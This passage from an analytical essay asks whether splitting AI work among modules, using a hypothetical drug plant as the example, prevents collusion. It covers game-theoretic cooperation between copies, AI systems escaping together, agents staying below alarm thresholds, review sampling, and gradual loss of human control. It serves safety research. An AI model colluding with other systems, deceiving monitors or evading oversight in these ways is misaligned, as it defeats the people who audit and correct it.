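Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, ask how much information programs need about each other to cooperate, with oversight of AI in mind. They took eight short programs and varied how much information each had about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). Programs that required 80% confidence before cooperating all defected in equilibrium when the level was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population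 reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a level of only 0.14, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an open problem in logic, but cooperation at high transparency doesn't. These numbers shouldn't be applied to language models, but it may still be true that a modest leak of information could take a system from no collusion to complete collusion.

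They also prove that if each player can change what it does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. With the payoffs above, that means mutual reporting. In the plant, inspector B can't reward A's silence if B never learns anything that depends on whether A is disposed to report. But the theorem is about one player changing its choice while the other's stays fixed. It doesn't cover copies that each regard their choice as settling both, and hiding information about behaviour from them might achieve much less.

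| Route to cooperation | What a player must have | Whether a plant module would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for an exact copy | The other's complete code | No, unless it can open the model files |
| Proof | Complete code and a proof about what it will do | No, and such proofs are out of reach for large neural networks |
| Simulation | A working copy of the other, and time to run it | Only if both use the same model |
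| Similarity | One credible sign of likeness | Quite possibly, if both use the same model |

A small image classifier that receives only photographs fails every row of the table. The LLM-based modules are harder to rule out, because a module could predict another that shares its model by working out what it would do in the other's position. To do this, it needs to know that the other exists, which model it uses and roughly what instructions it has. A company can withhold these facts, though a free-text field might reveal some of them.

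Language models can handle the reasoning when the programs are short. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code, and populations of models that wrote programs to play each other settled into approximate program equilibria. However, the researchers told those models that they were in a game and asked them to write strategies for it. In the plant, the company chooses the modules and does not want conditional colluders. Applying these theorems to the plant therefore requires assuming that the modules would adopt such strategies unprompted, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects of very high intelligence.

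Even where cooperation is stable, it may not happen, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium in all of these games. The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues support Yudkowsky here, because with full transparency every population they sampled from the eight programs moved to full cooperation. But in the simulations, the more successful programs multiplied over many rounds, which cannot happen in a plant that fixes its modules in advance.

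### Whether opposed goals prevent a deal

Drexler's conditions include opposed aims. One participant in the 2022 discussion went further and argued that two AI systems with different long-term goals must be in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, because each wants the whole universe arranged its own way. Any alliance between them would then last only while it suited both. The commenter TekhneMakre replied that this leaves out the possibility that people switch both systems off, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reply.

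| Outcome | Value to system 1 | Value to system 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 gets everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total here differs between rows, whereas in a zero-sum game, or one that a change of scale would make zero-sum, it is the same in every row. If the systems could escape together and then toss a coin for control of the universe, each could expect 0.5, compared with 0 if people switch them off. Even a system with a 1% chance of winning would prefer to escape. For the game to be zero-sum, each system would have to mind the other's victory as much as it valued its own, so that losing counted as −1. The coin toss would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being switched off, and neither system would have a reason to help the other escape.

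The first participant had two answers. One was that it was very unlikely in the long run that both systems would be switched off, since some AI would eventually be strong enough to win. That may be so, but an alliance that lasts only until people have lost control would still be a disaster for them. The better answer was that people are players too, so a system might side with them against the other system, especially if it shares some of their aims. Yudkowsky again replies that people can't take part in such bargains because they can't predict the systems well enough. This seems too strong for systems near human level, since people regularly make workable deals with each other without anything like access to each other's source code.

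Yudkowsky agreed that a system might have a reason to betray its partner if their goals really were opposite, but he thought creating such goals would take far more control than current training gives. The other participant thought it would be easy, because anyone can reverse the sign of a score. But a model trained on the reversed score may not end up with the reversed aim, and even opposed scores can leave a shared interest. Suppose the plant rewards one inspector for each defect it finds and another for each false alarm it exposes. They disagree about every doubtful tablet, but if they care about future rewards, neither wants the quality unit to discover a fault that would get both replaced. An inspector that cares only about the photograph in front of it doesn't share that interest. Yudkowsky's side therefore wins the argument about zero-sum games, but the result matters only for modules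 with aims that extend beyond their current tasks.

### Drexler's replies

In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler insisted that dismissing a promising approach takes something like a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof. He said that *some* possible set of 20 superintelligences of course contains one that would betray the rest, since nearly anything coherent is possible, but that what matters is which systems people can reach by training enormous neural networks whose workings they don't understand. That is a fair response to an existence claim, but neither he nor Drexler shows whether people could find a safe set.

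Drexler also objected to the word "superintelligences" because it suggests a population of minds, each with its own interests to bargain over. In his view, a system can be highly intelligent without having any interests.

Adam Jermyn, who also took part in the discussion, thought it reasonably likely that copies of a model would collude and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler conceded that copies give identical answers to identical questions, including deceptive answers, and that they might also support each other's deceptions when the questions differ. For some purposes, then, designers have to count any number of copies as one source of information.

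Drexler still saw some use for copies. Designers can restrict communication so that copies can't coordinate on anything they would have to learn after the work begins. They can also withhold a shared clock, which makes it hard for copies to act at the same moment or in a planned order. Auditors can save a copy's state and run it again offline with many small changes to the question. A copy that deceives in only some of the variations risks exposure, and it can't easily tell which run is the real one. These measures work best against schemes that need timing or new information, and less well against two copies that would independently decide to approve a bad batch.

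The last disagreement was about usefulness. Yudkowsky could believe that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate with each other, but he asked how they would protect the world from stronger systems that somebody else builds six months later. Drexler replied that systems with bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and looking for weaknesses. People could use them to build defences first, with far greater physical resources than any later attacker would have. One can accept Drexler's view of collusion and still doubt that the defences would be built fast enough.

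### Large ensembles and small ones

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He finds Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed ensembles. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, such as a debate in which two AI systems argue before a judge, the probability of collusion approaches 1 as the systems become more capable.

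Using more modules might make collusion less likely. Suppose each module would join a scheme with probability 0.95, and one refusal ruins it. If the modules decide independently, two of them will collude 90% of the time, but 20 will do so only 36% of the time. If the modules are copies that always decide alike, they will collude 95% of the time, however many there are. And if greater capability raises each module's probability to 0.999, 20 independent modules will collude 98% of the time. So a large ensemble helps only if its members differ and a fair number of them might refuse. Yudkowsky would expect both conditions to fail at high enough capability.

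Dalrymple's other suggestion, which doesn't depend on anyone refusing, is to use algorithms in which a hint affects how quickly the answer arrives but not whether it is correct. Branch and bound, a standard method for scheduling problems, splits the possible schedules into groups and discards a group once it has proved that nothing in it can beat the best schedule found so far. An AI module could suggest which group to examine next. A malicious suggestion would waste time, but it couldn't make the algorithm accept a bad schedule as the best one, because the algorithm would still check every step. The module might influence which of several equally good schedules is chosen, which leaves it a small unintended channel, but hardly one large enough to let it seize control of anything. This approach would suit the plant's scheduling module well, but not quality inspection, where no algorithm can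 prove that a tablet is good.

### One subject and an alarm

Yudkowsky would rather build a single system that thinks about one subject. The example in the exchange was nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual molecules. The system would design such machines for one specific use, and its makers would try to make it accept correction. It would be meant to avoid thinking about AI design, its programmers or any other mind. The makers would use whatever partial ability they have to see its internal workings to trigger an alarm if it starts to reason about minds.

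The reasoning is nearly the reverse of Drexler's. AIs that check each other for deception have to be good at thinking about deception. If they ever cooperate, they will already have the skills they need to deceive people. A system that knows only chemistry and mechanics would have to develop those skills first, which might trigger the alarm.

Yudkowsky takes an alarm to mean that the makers' basic assumptions have failed, and that they have to shut the research down rather than delete the offending train of thought and carry on. Suppose the alarm catches 90% of such thoughts. If the makers carry on after each alarm, the chance that at least one of 20 gets past is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Training the system until the alarm stops ringing would be no better, because that partly rewards thoughts the alarm can't detect. Yudkowsky thinks even this design would probably fail, and recommends it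 only as less hopeless than the alternative.

Another participant doubted that anyone could know in advance that the necessary technology could be designed without thinking about minds. The plant has a milder form of this problem. Its process design module could perhaps manage with chemistry alone, but the purchasing module has to anticipate what suppliers will do, so an alarm for thoughts about minds would go off constantly. The proposal also requires a highly capable system that knows very little about people, whereas LLMs learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, much of it about each other.

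## The case that people can lose control without any collusion

According to the third view of divided systems, a plant could end up in a state that nobody chose and nobody can easily undo, even if every module did exactly what its designers asked. An alarm that detects modules thinking about other minds would not go off in that case.

### How the plant could drift

Suppose the plant also makes a tablet for a rare form of epilepsy, which 9,000 people take. The company scores the scheduling module on packs per press-hour. Switching a press from one medicine to another takes four hours, and the press then makes 10,000 packs an hour. A run of 400,000 packs of the blood-pressure tablet takes 44 hours, or about 9,100 packs an hour. A run of 20,000 packs of the epilepsy tablet takes six hours, or about 3,300 packs an hour. So the scheduling module puts the epilepsy tablet at the end of the month,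 where it gets delayed whenever a press breaks down.

Some pharmacies switch suppliers because of late deliveries, and orders for the tablet fall by a tenth each quarter. The forecasting module predicts every fall correctly. The purchasing module has a cost target, so it drops the expensive contract for the active ingredient. After two years, 43% of the orders remain (0.9⁸), and the maintenance module stops servicing press tools that are hardly used. The directors see accurate forecasts, low costs and record output. If the other supplier then fails, the plant will need months to start making the tablet again.

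Nobody decided to abandon these patients, and an auditor looking for who was at fault would find only good performance reports. Each module here would act the same way whatever the other modules' goals were, unlike in the tacit collusion over the inspection camera.

The directors could have prevented this with one rule about minimum supplies, if they had thought of it. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why people might keep thinking of such rules too late. Some goals are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and others are hard to measure, such as reducing actual crime. Trial and error works well only on easily measured goals, and machine learning makes it far more powerful, so the gap widens between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. A police force could end up reducing complaints by suppressing them. For a while people would notice and choose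 better measures. As the system grew more complex, they would need AI to choose the measures too, and they would have to judge that AI by something they could measure.

Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time. The essay also describes a faster loss of control, in which a war or a cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions unlike their training, and their failures cause other systems to fail. Much of this second scenario concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but such a cascade could happen without them.

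The essay is about what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Christiano wrote in the comments that in the median outcome, people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, also commenting, doubted that a half-controlled world would last. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo most of the damage, while people who could no longer undo the damage would soon lose nearly everything else. In the plant, an honest adviser that could see all the records would presumably tell the directors about the epilepsy tablet in the first year. Whether they acted on the advice would depend partly on what their competitors were doing.

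### The production web

The best-known story of this kind centres on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines a "production web" of automated firms that trade with one another. The table shows the story step by step.

| What happens | What people lose |
|---|---|
| Software companies sell assistants that can manage a firm's staff, and firms that don't use them fall behind | The option of running a firm the old way |
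| Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with each other until they need nothing from outside | Their leverage as suppliers |
| One firm develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software, and machines replace nearly all staff, who retire on generous terms | Employees who could refuse an order or report it |
| The firms stop waiting for banks that people run and switch to digital currencies | The paper trail that auditors need |
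| Goods become very cheap | A legal case, since competition law asks whether consumers are worse off |
| The firms' sites become well defended, and everyone's basic needs depend on them | The ability to stop the firms |
| Production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen | The means to survive |

In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the strict ones relax theirs or fall behind. All three versions end the same way, and Critch calls the process behind them a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever people or machines carry out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters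 who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so switching off one firm's AI would mostly create an opening for another firm.

One admiring reviewer of the essay doubted that economies are this efficient, since big firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can object. Christiano raised the more basic objection that the firms' software seems misaligned in the ordinary sense. If each firm's AI served its shareholders, it could compete just as hard and still give them the profits, and it would certainly try to keep them supplied with oxygen. Critch replied that a board might start by meeting regularly with its automated chief executive, find that the firm was losing deals because of the meetings, and tell the software to stop consulting it. Every board would wish that the others would slow down. Christiano considers an executive that keeps its board content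 while drifting away from what the board wants a textbook case of misalignment.

This disagreement is partly about a word, but it affects where people should put their effort. Christiano would work on making each system serve its owner, and Critch would work on agreements that let owners stop racing. They also disagree about how much a firm gives up by looking after people. Suppose most firms reinvest 99% of their earnings, one firm reinvests 95%, and growth is proportional to reinvestment. When the others have grown 10,000-fold, the firm that reinvests less has grown about 6,900-fold and still has 69% of its original share. That decline is slow enough to leave plenty of time for taxes or treaties to correct it. But if human oversight halves a firm's growth rate, the firm grows only 100-fold in the same period and keeps 1% of its original share.

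### Why people might be unable to reverse it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. Labour's share of the American economy, for instance, had stayed near 60% for over a century when the paper appeared. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less, which hints at what happens when institutions don't need people.

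If AI does the work, institutions can drift away from what people want even while each AI system meets its specification. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that AI will soon do, which speeds up the handover. This is how the plant would lose the planners who could run it by hand. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same loop inside institutions, which treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck and delegate more of it until people lack the skill to challenge the results.

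Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. If a government taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. People might also keep growing richer while their share of the decisions shrank. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, AI systems included, wouldn't want the changes reversed.

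The argument's weakness is that it relies on a long causal chain, which people could interrupt at many points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is reasonable for now, given how fast progress has been. It is less obvious that voters would stay passive for decades while their influence declined, though Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms would use their growing wealth to shape opinion and policy.

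### A general intelligence that nobody built

People could also misjudge what a divided system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general on its own. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and an orchestrator writes a financial report none of them could have produced alone. They expect economics to favour this arrangement, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks.

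Drexler thought people could benefit from the general ability of a collection of services without building a general agent. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite his model but worry that this ability might arrive unnoticed. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal it. It could appear suddenly when somebody installs a better orchestrator, or without any orchestrator if agents can find and buy each other's skills. People might even be part of the network, doing small specialised jobs towards objectives that the network sets itself. Limiting what each module can do therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on what the whole network can do, although the network would still need some way to pursue an aim before the extra ability became a threat.

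They propose four layers of protection.

| Layer | What it includes | What it could mean for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Checked gateways to the outside world, tamper-proof records, automatic halts, charges for burdening others, deposits that agents forfeit if they cause harm | Every purchase order leaves through one gateway |
| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to hostile inputs, a reliable way to stop each agent, separate containment | A module passes tests before it joins |
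| Monitoring and oversight | Live indicators of risk, independent human overseers, searches for clusters of agents that have become a single capable unit | The quality unit sees which modules have begun to depend on each other |
| Regulation | Legal liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power | An insurer charges more for recipes that nobody has reviewed |

The four layers protect each other only if they fail for different reasons, and pressure to work faster could weaken them all at once. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The researchers hope that safety certificates will command a higher price. They also warn that agents may learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so they want overseers to keep the thresholds secret and change them. Another risk they raise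 is that a powerful group could capture the central infrastructure. Much of their proposal is still undeveloped and untested. Its best idea is that visible transactions between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning of one large agent.

### What reviewers can see

Nearly every proposal includes human review, so it matters how much that review catches. A group that owns 500 plants, each of which changes its calendar 400 times a day, would make 200,000 decisions a day. If staff picked 2,000 of them (1%) at random and spent three minutes on each, the work would keep about 13 people busy for a 7.5-hour day.

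Each decision then has a 1% chance of review. Suppose a harmful course of action takes 100 steps, and a reviewer would recognise any one of them as harmful. The chance that all 100 escape review is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so reviewers have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If the course takes only ten steps, that chance falls to about 10%.

| Decisions reviewed per day | Reviewers | Chance of seeing a 100-step course | Chance of seeing a 10-step course |
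|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (1%) | 13 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 (5%) | 67 | 99% | 40% |
| 52,000 (26%) | 347 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Even these figures overstate how well random review works. With 2,000 reviews a day, the chance of seeing any of the 100-step course before it is half finished is 39%. If reviewers recognise one harmful step in five, their chance of ever catching it falls from 63% to 18%. For the epilepsy tablet, the chance of catching the problem is roughly zero at any sample size, because each calendar change was a sensible way to use a press.

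The same 13 people could instead read every plan above a set level of consequence, such as a new recipe or a commitment of more than €50,000. If there are 40 such plans a day, each gets two and a half hours of review. Reviewers who recognise four harmful plans in five will stop 80% of the harmful courses that need such a plan, before anything has happened and however few steps those courses take. This is a much better use of their time, and it fits the arrangement in which people choose among plans that AI systems propose.

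Its weakness is that people would miss a series of changes that each fall below the threshold, such as ten commitments of €49,000 or the loss of a tenth of a medicine's orders each quarter. An ordinary program can help by adding up small changes over time. If people had to review any medicine whose output fell more than 20% in a year, they would see the epilepsy tablet in the third quarter, when its orders were down 27%. The staff should also keep some random checks below the threshold, since nobody will have thought of every total worth tracking.

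According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), staff at these companies already review a small subset of what AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have made a first pass to narrow down what people read. This can work very well. An AI reviewer that reads everything and has an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful step would miss all ten steps of a harmful course of action about one time in a thousand. But if the reviewer shares a blind spot with the modules, it may pass all ten steps, and the people downstream will see none of them, whereas a purely random sample would still have had a 10% chance of catching the problem. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that such a failure looks like agreement, because every agent reaches the same conclusion and none raises a flag.

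### Which safeguards survive a race for speed

A safeguard that works in a plant under little pressure may be dropped if a rival without it can act sooner. Four commonly proposed safeguards differ a good deal in how much they slow down operations.

Approving a plan adds little delay when the plan itself is slow. If a new press takes a year to install, a day's review adds 0.3% to the time. But an offer of cheap lactose that lasts ten minutes will expire before anybody reads it, so the directors would have to approve a month's purchasing policy instead of each purchase. Competition is more likely to turn approval into a formality than to abolish it. Critch tells another story in which two countries use systems to watch for attacks. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other people retaliate, under public instructions to act on what the system reports. In both versions,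 a false alarm destroys everyone. A director who has five minutes and only the module's own summary is in much the same position as the people in the second version. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns against treating people's approval as a measure of how well they oversee, and calls for audits of approvals against independent measures. The plant could do this by mixing deliberately bad plans with the real ones.

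Budgets limit scale. A purchasing module with a budget of €200,000 between reviews can commit no more than that before somebody looks, whether it places one order or ten thousand. The plant could also limit speed by letting calendar changes take effect only four times a day. Planners would then compare four calendars instead of following 400 changes. After a breakdown, the plant would wait three hours on average for a new calendar, so a press that fails once a month would lose about 0.4% of its time. Most manufacturers could accept that delay, but a firm that trades shares by the millisecond could not, and it would be under pressure to raise the limit each time a rival did. Budgets also don't prevent drift that stays within them, as the epilepsy tablet's did.

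Circuit breakers halt activity automatically when some indicator crosses a threshold. They cost a firm almost nothing on ordinary days, so it has little reason to remove them, and they suit sudden trouble such as a tenfold jump in orders. But stopping the modules is only useful if the plant can manage without them. If staff practise by running the plant by hand one day a month, at 60% of normal output, the drill reduces annual production by about 1.3% and maintains the skills they would need during a stop. A company would probably cut this drill first in a bad year, which is a reason for regulators to require it.

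Making a named person responsible does not delay any decision. Tomašev and colleagues would tie every agent to a legal owner, much as company law holds a firm liable for what its employees do together. In slow drift, no single decision causes the loss, so the company should make a person answerable for an outcome, such as the continued supply of each medicine. That person needs the authority to overrule the modules' targets and enough understanding to use it. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a recorded talk by Christiano, describes a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. In that world, a responsible person could do little more than approve decisions and hope they were right, as the managers of the Michigan drug maker seem to have done.

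All four safeguards last longer when competitors have to adopt them too. Medicines regulators already apply the same rules to every plant that sells in their market, so the industry is better placed than most. Getting countries to adopt the same safeguards is harder. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get round it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its rivals keep people in control of their weapons, since a fully autonomous enemy is more dangerous than a human one. Competing firms have less reason to want each other to keep people in control, unless one firm's failure could bring down the rest.

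### What evidence would settle it

The third view rests so far on stories, historical comparisons and economic reasoning. Researchers could test its central claim, that competition drives out oversight, by simulating twenty competing companies whose modules have each passed thorough tests. Half the companies would use all four safeguards and half would use none. If the first group kept most of its market share over ten simulated years, the claim would look weak. If its share dwindled, safeguards that a single company adopts voluntarily would be close to useless, and the case for common rules would be strong.

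A variation of the experiment would test Critch's position against Christiano's. The researchers would give every company an honest AI adviser that understands its directors' wishes and can see the whole operation. If the companies then corrected their drift, that would support Christiano's view that better alignment of individual systems would solve most of the problem. Critch would be right that the companies need a way to make agreements with one another if the directors heard the warnings but carried on because their rivals did.

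Simulated directors may not behave like real ones, so evidence from working companies would be stronger. Auditors could plant harmless imitations of 10-step and 100-step schemes and record how many the reviewers find. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Those figures could rise for good reasons, so they would be most useful alongside the results of stop drills. If unsupervised spending rose every year while it became harder to run plants by hand for a day, people would be losing control, even if every module behaved well.

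## Whether a divided system can do the work of a single agent

A company won't run its plant on narrow modules, however safe they are, if a rival with a single broad agent can make the same tablets for much less. It might also start with six modules and merge them one by one whenever that saves money. Competition could therefore undo the division before anyone learns whether it prevents collusion. How likely that is depends on how much performance a company loses by dividing the task, and on whether better models shrink or increase that loss.

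### Tools, agents and specialists

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares tool AIs, which only answer questions, with agent AIs, which act by themselves. A tool AI is like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to people. Gwern expects agents to be both faster and more intelligent than tools.

The point about speed rests on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. Chess players who teamed up with programs once helped a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but from about 2007 human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

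Gwern also thinks that acting makes a system more intelligent, since an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. The essay includes a short proof. An agent can always refrain from acting, which turns it into a tool, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. (This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when to refrain.)

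These arguments count against human approval more than against division. Drexler's services can act, and the purchasing module places real orders. Approval also adds little delay where the physical work is slow, as when the plant installs a new press. The proof covers performance but not risk. A fitter with keys to every room is at least as useful as one with keys only to the machine hall, but few plants hand out keys on that basis, because the extra keys add risk.

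Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, criticised the idea of dividing work among services in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are also hard to divide. To write the comments, Ngo had to keep updating an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and it isn't obvious how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

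Ngo also doubted that people would divide tasks in the right places. Learned representations were already beating hand-made ones on fairly simple problems, so Ngo expected modules to be very uncompetitive if people had to specify their interfaces, or even understand them. If many services need the same mental faculties, merging the services would also be more efficient.

The economist Robin Hanson thought such critics were repeating an old mistake. He recalls in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to take over the economy. Most scholars no longer believe this would happen, even without regulation. A firm does better to make a part itself if the part has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, buying from a specialist is usually more efficient. Hanson expects AI services to follow the same pattern, and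 notes that even the best machine learning systems have plenty of internal structure.

The comparison with firms is imperfect, because firms stay small partly because a manager can follow only so much, whereas a company can copy a model as often as it likes. Ngo has since proved largely right about shared faculties, as one general LLM can now write recipes, plan schedules and negotiate with suppliers. But developers often run many separate instances of that model, each with its own instructions and tools. Whether those instances do better with divided information and permissions is still disputed. Hanson's rule about when to make and when to buy predicts the experimental results fairly well.

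### A million steps without an error

The most striking success for division involves the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. LLMs that tried to write the whole solution in one go had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

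Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call of a small LLM. The call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The calls are stateless modules that exchange human-designed information. The interface is also tiny. Twenty disks on three pegs have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, legal positions, so 32 bits can describe one, which isn't much more than the 21 bits of the plant's maintenance message.

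One mistake would ruin the solution, so the researchers kept asking for answers to each step until one led every other by *k* votes. They also threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model had become confused.

Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p* and that all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. Any run of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k* has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer ahead by *k*. The first run contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. If *p* is 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99ᵏ to 1, and the chance of a wrong step is 1/(1 + 99ᵏ).

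| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps in the whole task | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96,059,602 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about one vote per step, or a third more, and makes success nearly certain where failure had been probable. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The model in the experiment made on the order of one error per thousand steps, so a lead of three was enough, and the system finished the puzzle without error.

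The formula assumes that errors are independent, but one step took 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. If a model is right only 40% of the time at some step, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a larger lead raises that percentage.

The puzzle is an easy case in other ways too. The prompt included a decomposition that people worked out long ago: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. A short program could follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test whether LLMs can carry out a plan, not find one.

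Each step also has exactly one right answer, which makes votes simple to count. Two good calendars for the plant might differ in every entry, so a vote that required exact matches might never end. Nothing unexpected happens to the disks either, whereas a plant's supplier can deliver late. In an early extension, LLM calls also proposed and voted on the decomposition. With enough votes, this system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but multiplication is another task that people know how to divide.

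### Where several agents help and where they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on messier tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that debated as equals, agents under an orchestrator, and agents that had an orchestrator and could also talk to each other. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets.

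| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so a rise in financial analysis performance from 35% to 63% is a gain of about 80%. On average across all results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously.

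Financial analysis can be divided among agents, with one reading the news, another reading company filings and a third looking at operations. Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes three quick steps: look up the recipe, place the stones, craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and had a second check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages. Hanson's rule roughly predicts this result, since each move in the game has to fit closely with the last.

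Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, dividing the work will help with fewer tasks as models improve. But with only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate this effect from the structure of the tasks. The command-line tasks, for example, gained almost nothing from extra agents, even though a single agent's success rate was well below 45%. The threshold may also differ for models newer than the 2025 ones tested, and companies tend to give better models harder work, which could keep single-agent success rates below it.

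In many earlier reports of success, teams of agents did better simply because they did more computing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends out others to search in parallel. The system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the gain to the extra tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

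*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audits nine studies that compare teams of agents with a single model. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single attempt by one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts. Against these fairer baselines, teams scored about four percentage points lower on average. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote among the same five agents before they debated 74.7%. This result is welcome for anyone worried about collusion, because agents don't need to communicate in a plain vote.

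Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent that sees everything and uses it perfectly will do at least as well as any team. Their reason is that an agent's message can't reveal more about the right answer than the information it was written from. They also gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that required several linked facts. The single agent came first or tied for first at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

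This argument applies especially to the plant, because its interfaces are designed to discard information. The maintenance module can report that press 2 will be out of use on Tuesday, but not that the press has begun to shake in a way that might crack thin tablets. The argument also implies that teams should catch up with a single agent when that agent has so much in front of it that it starts to overlook things.

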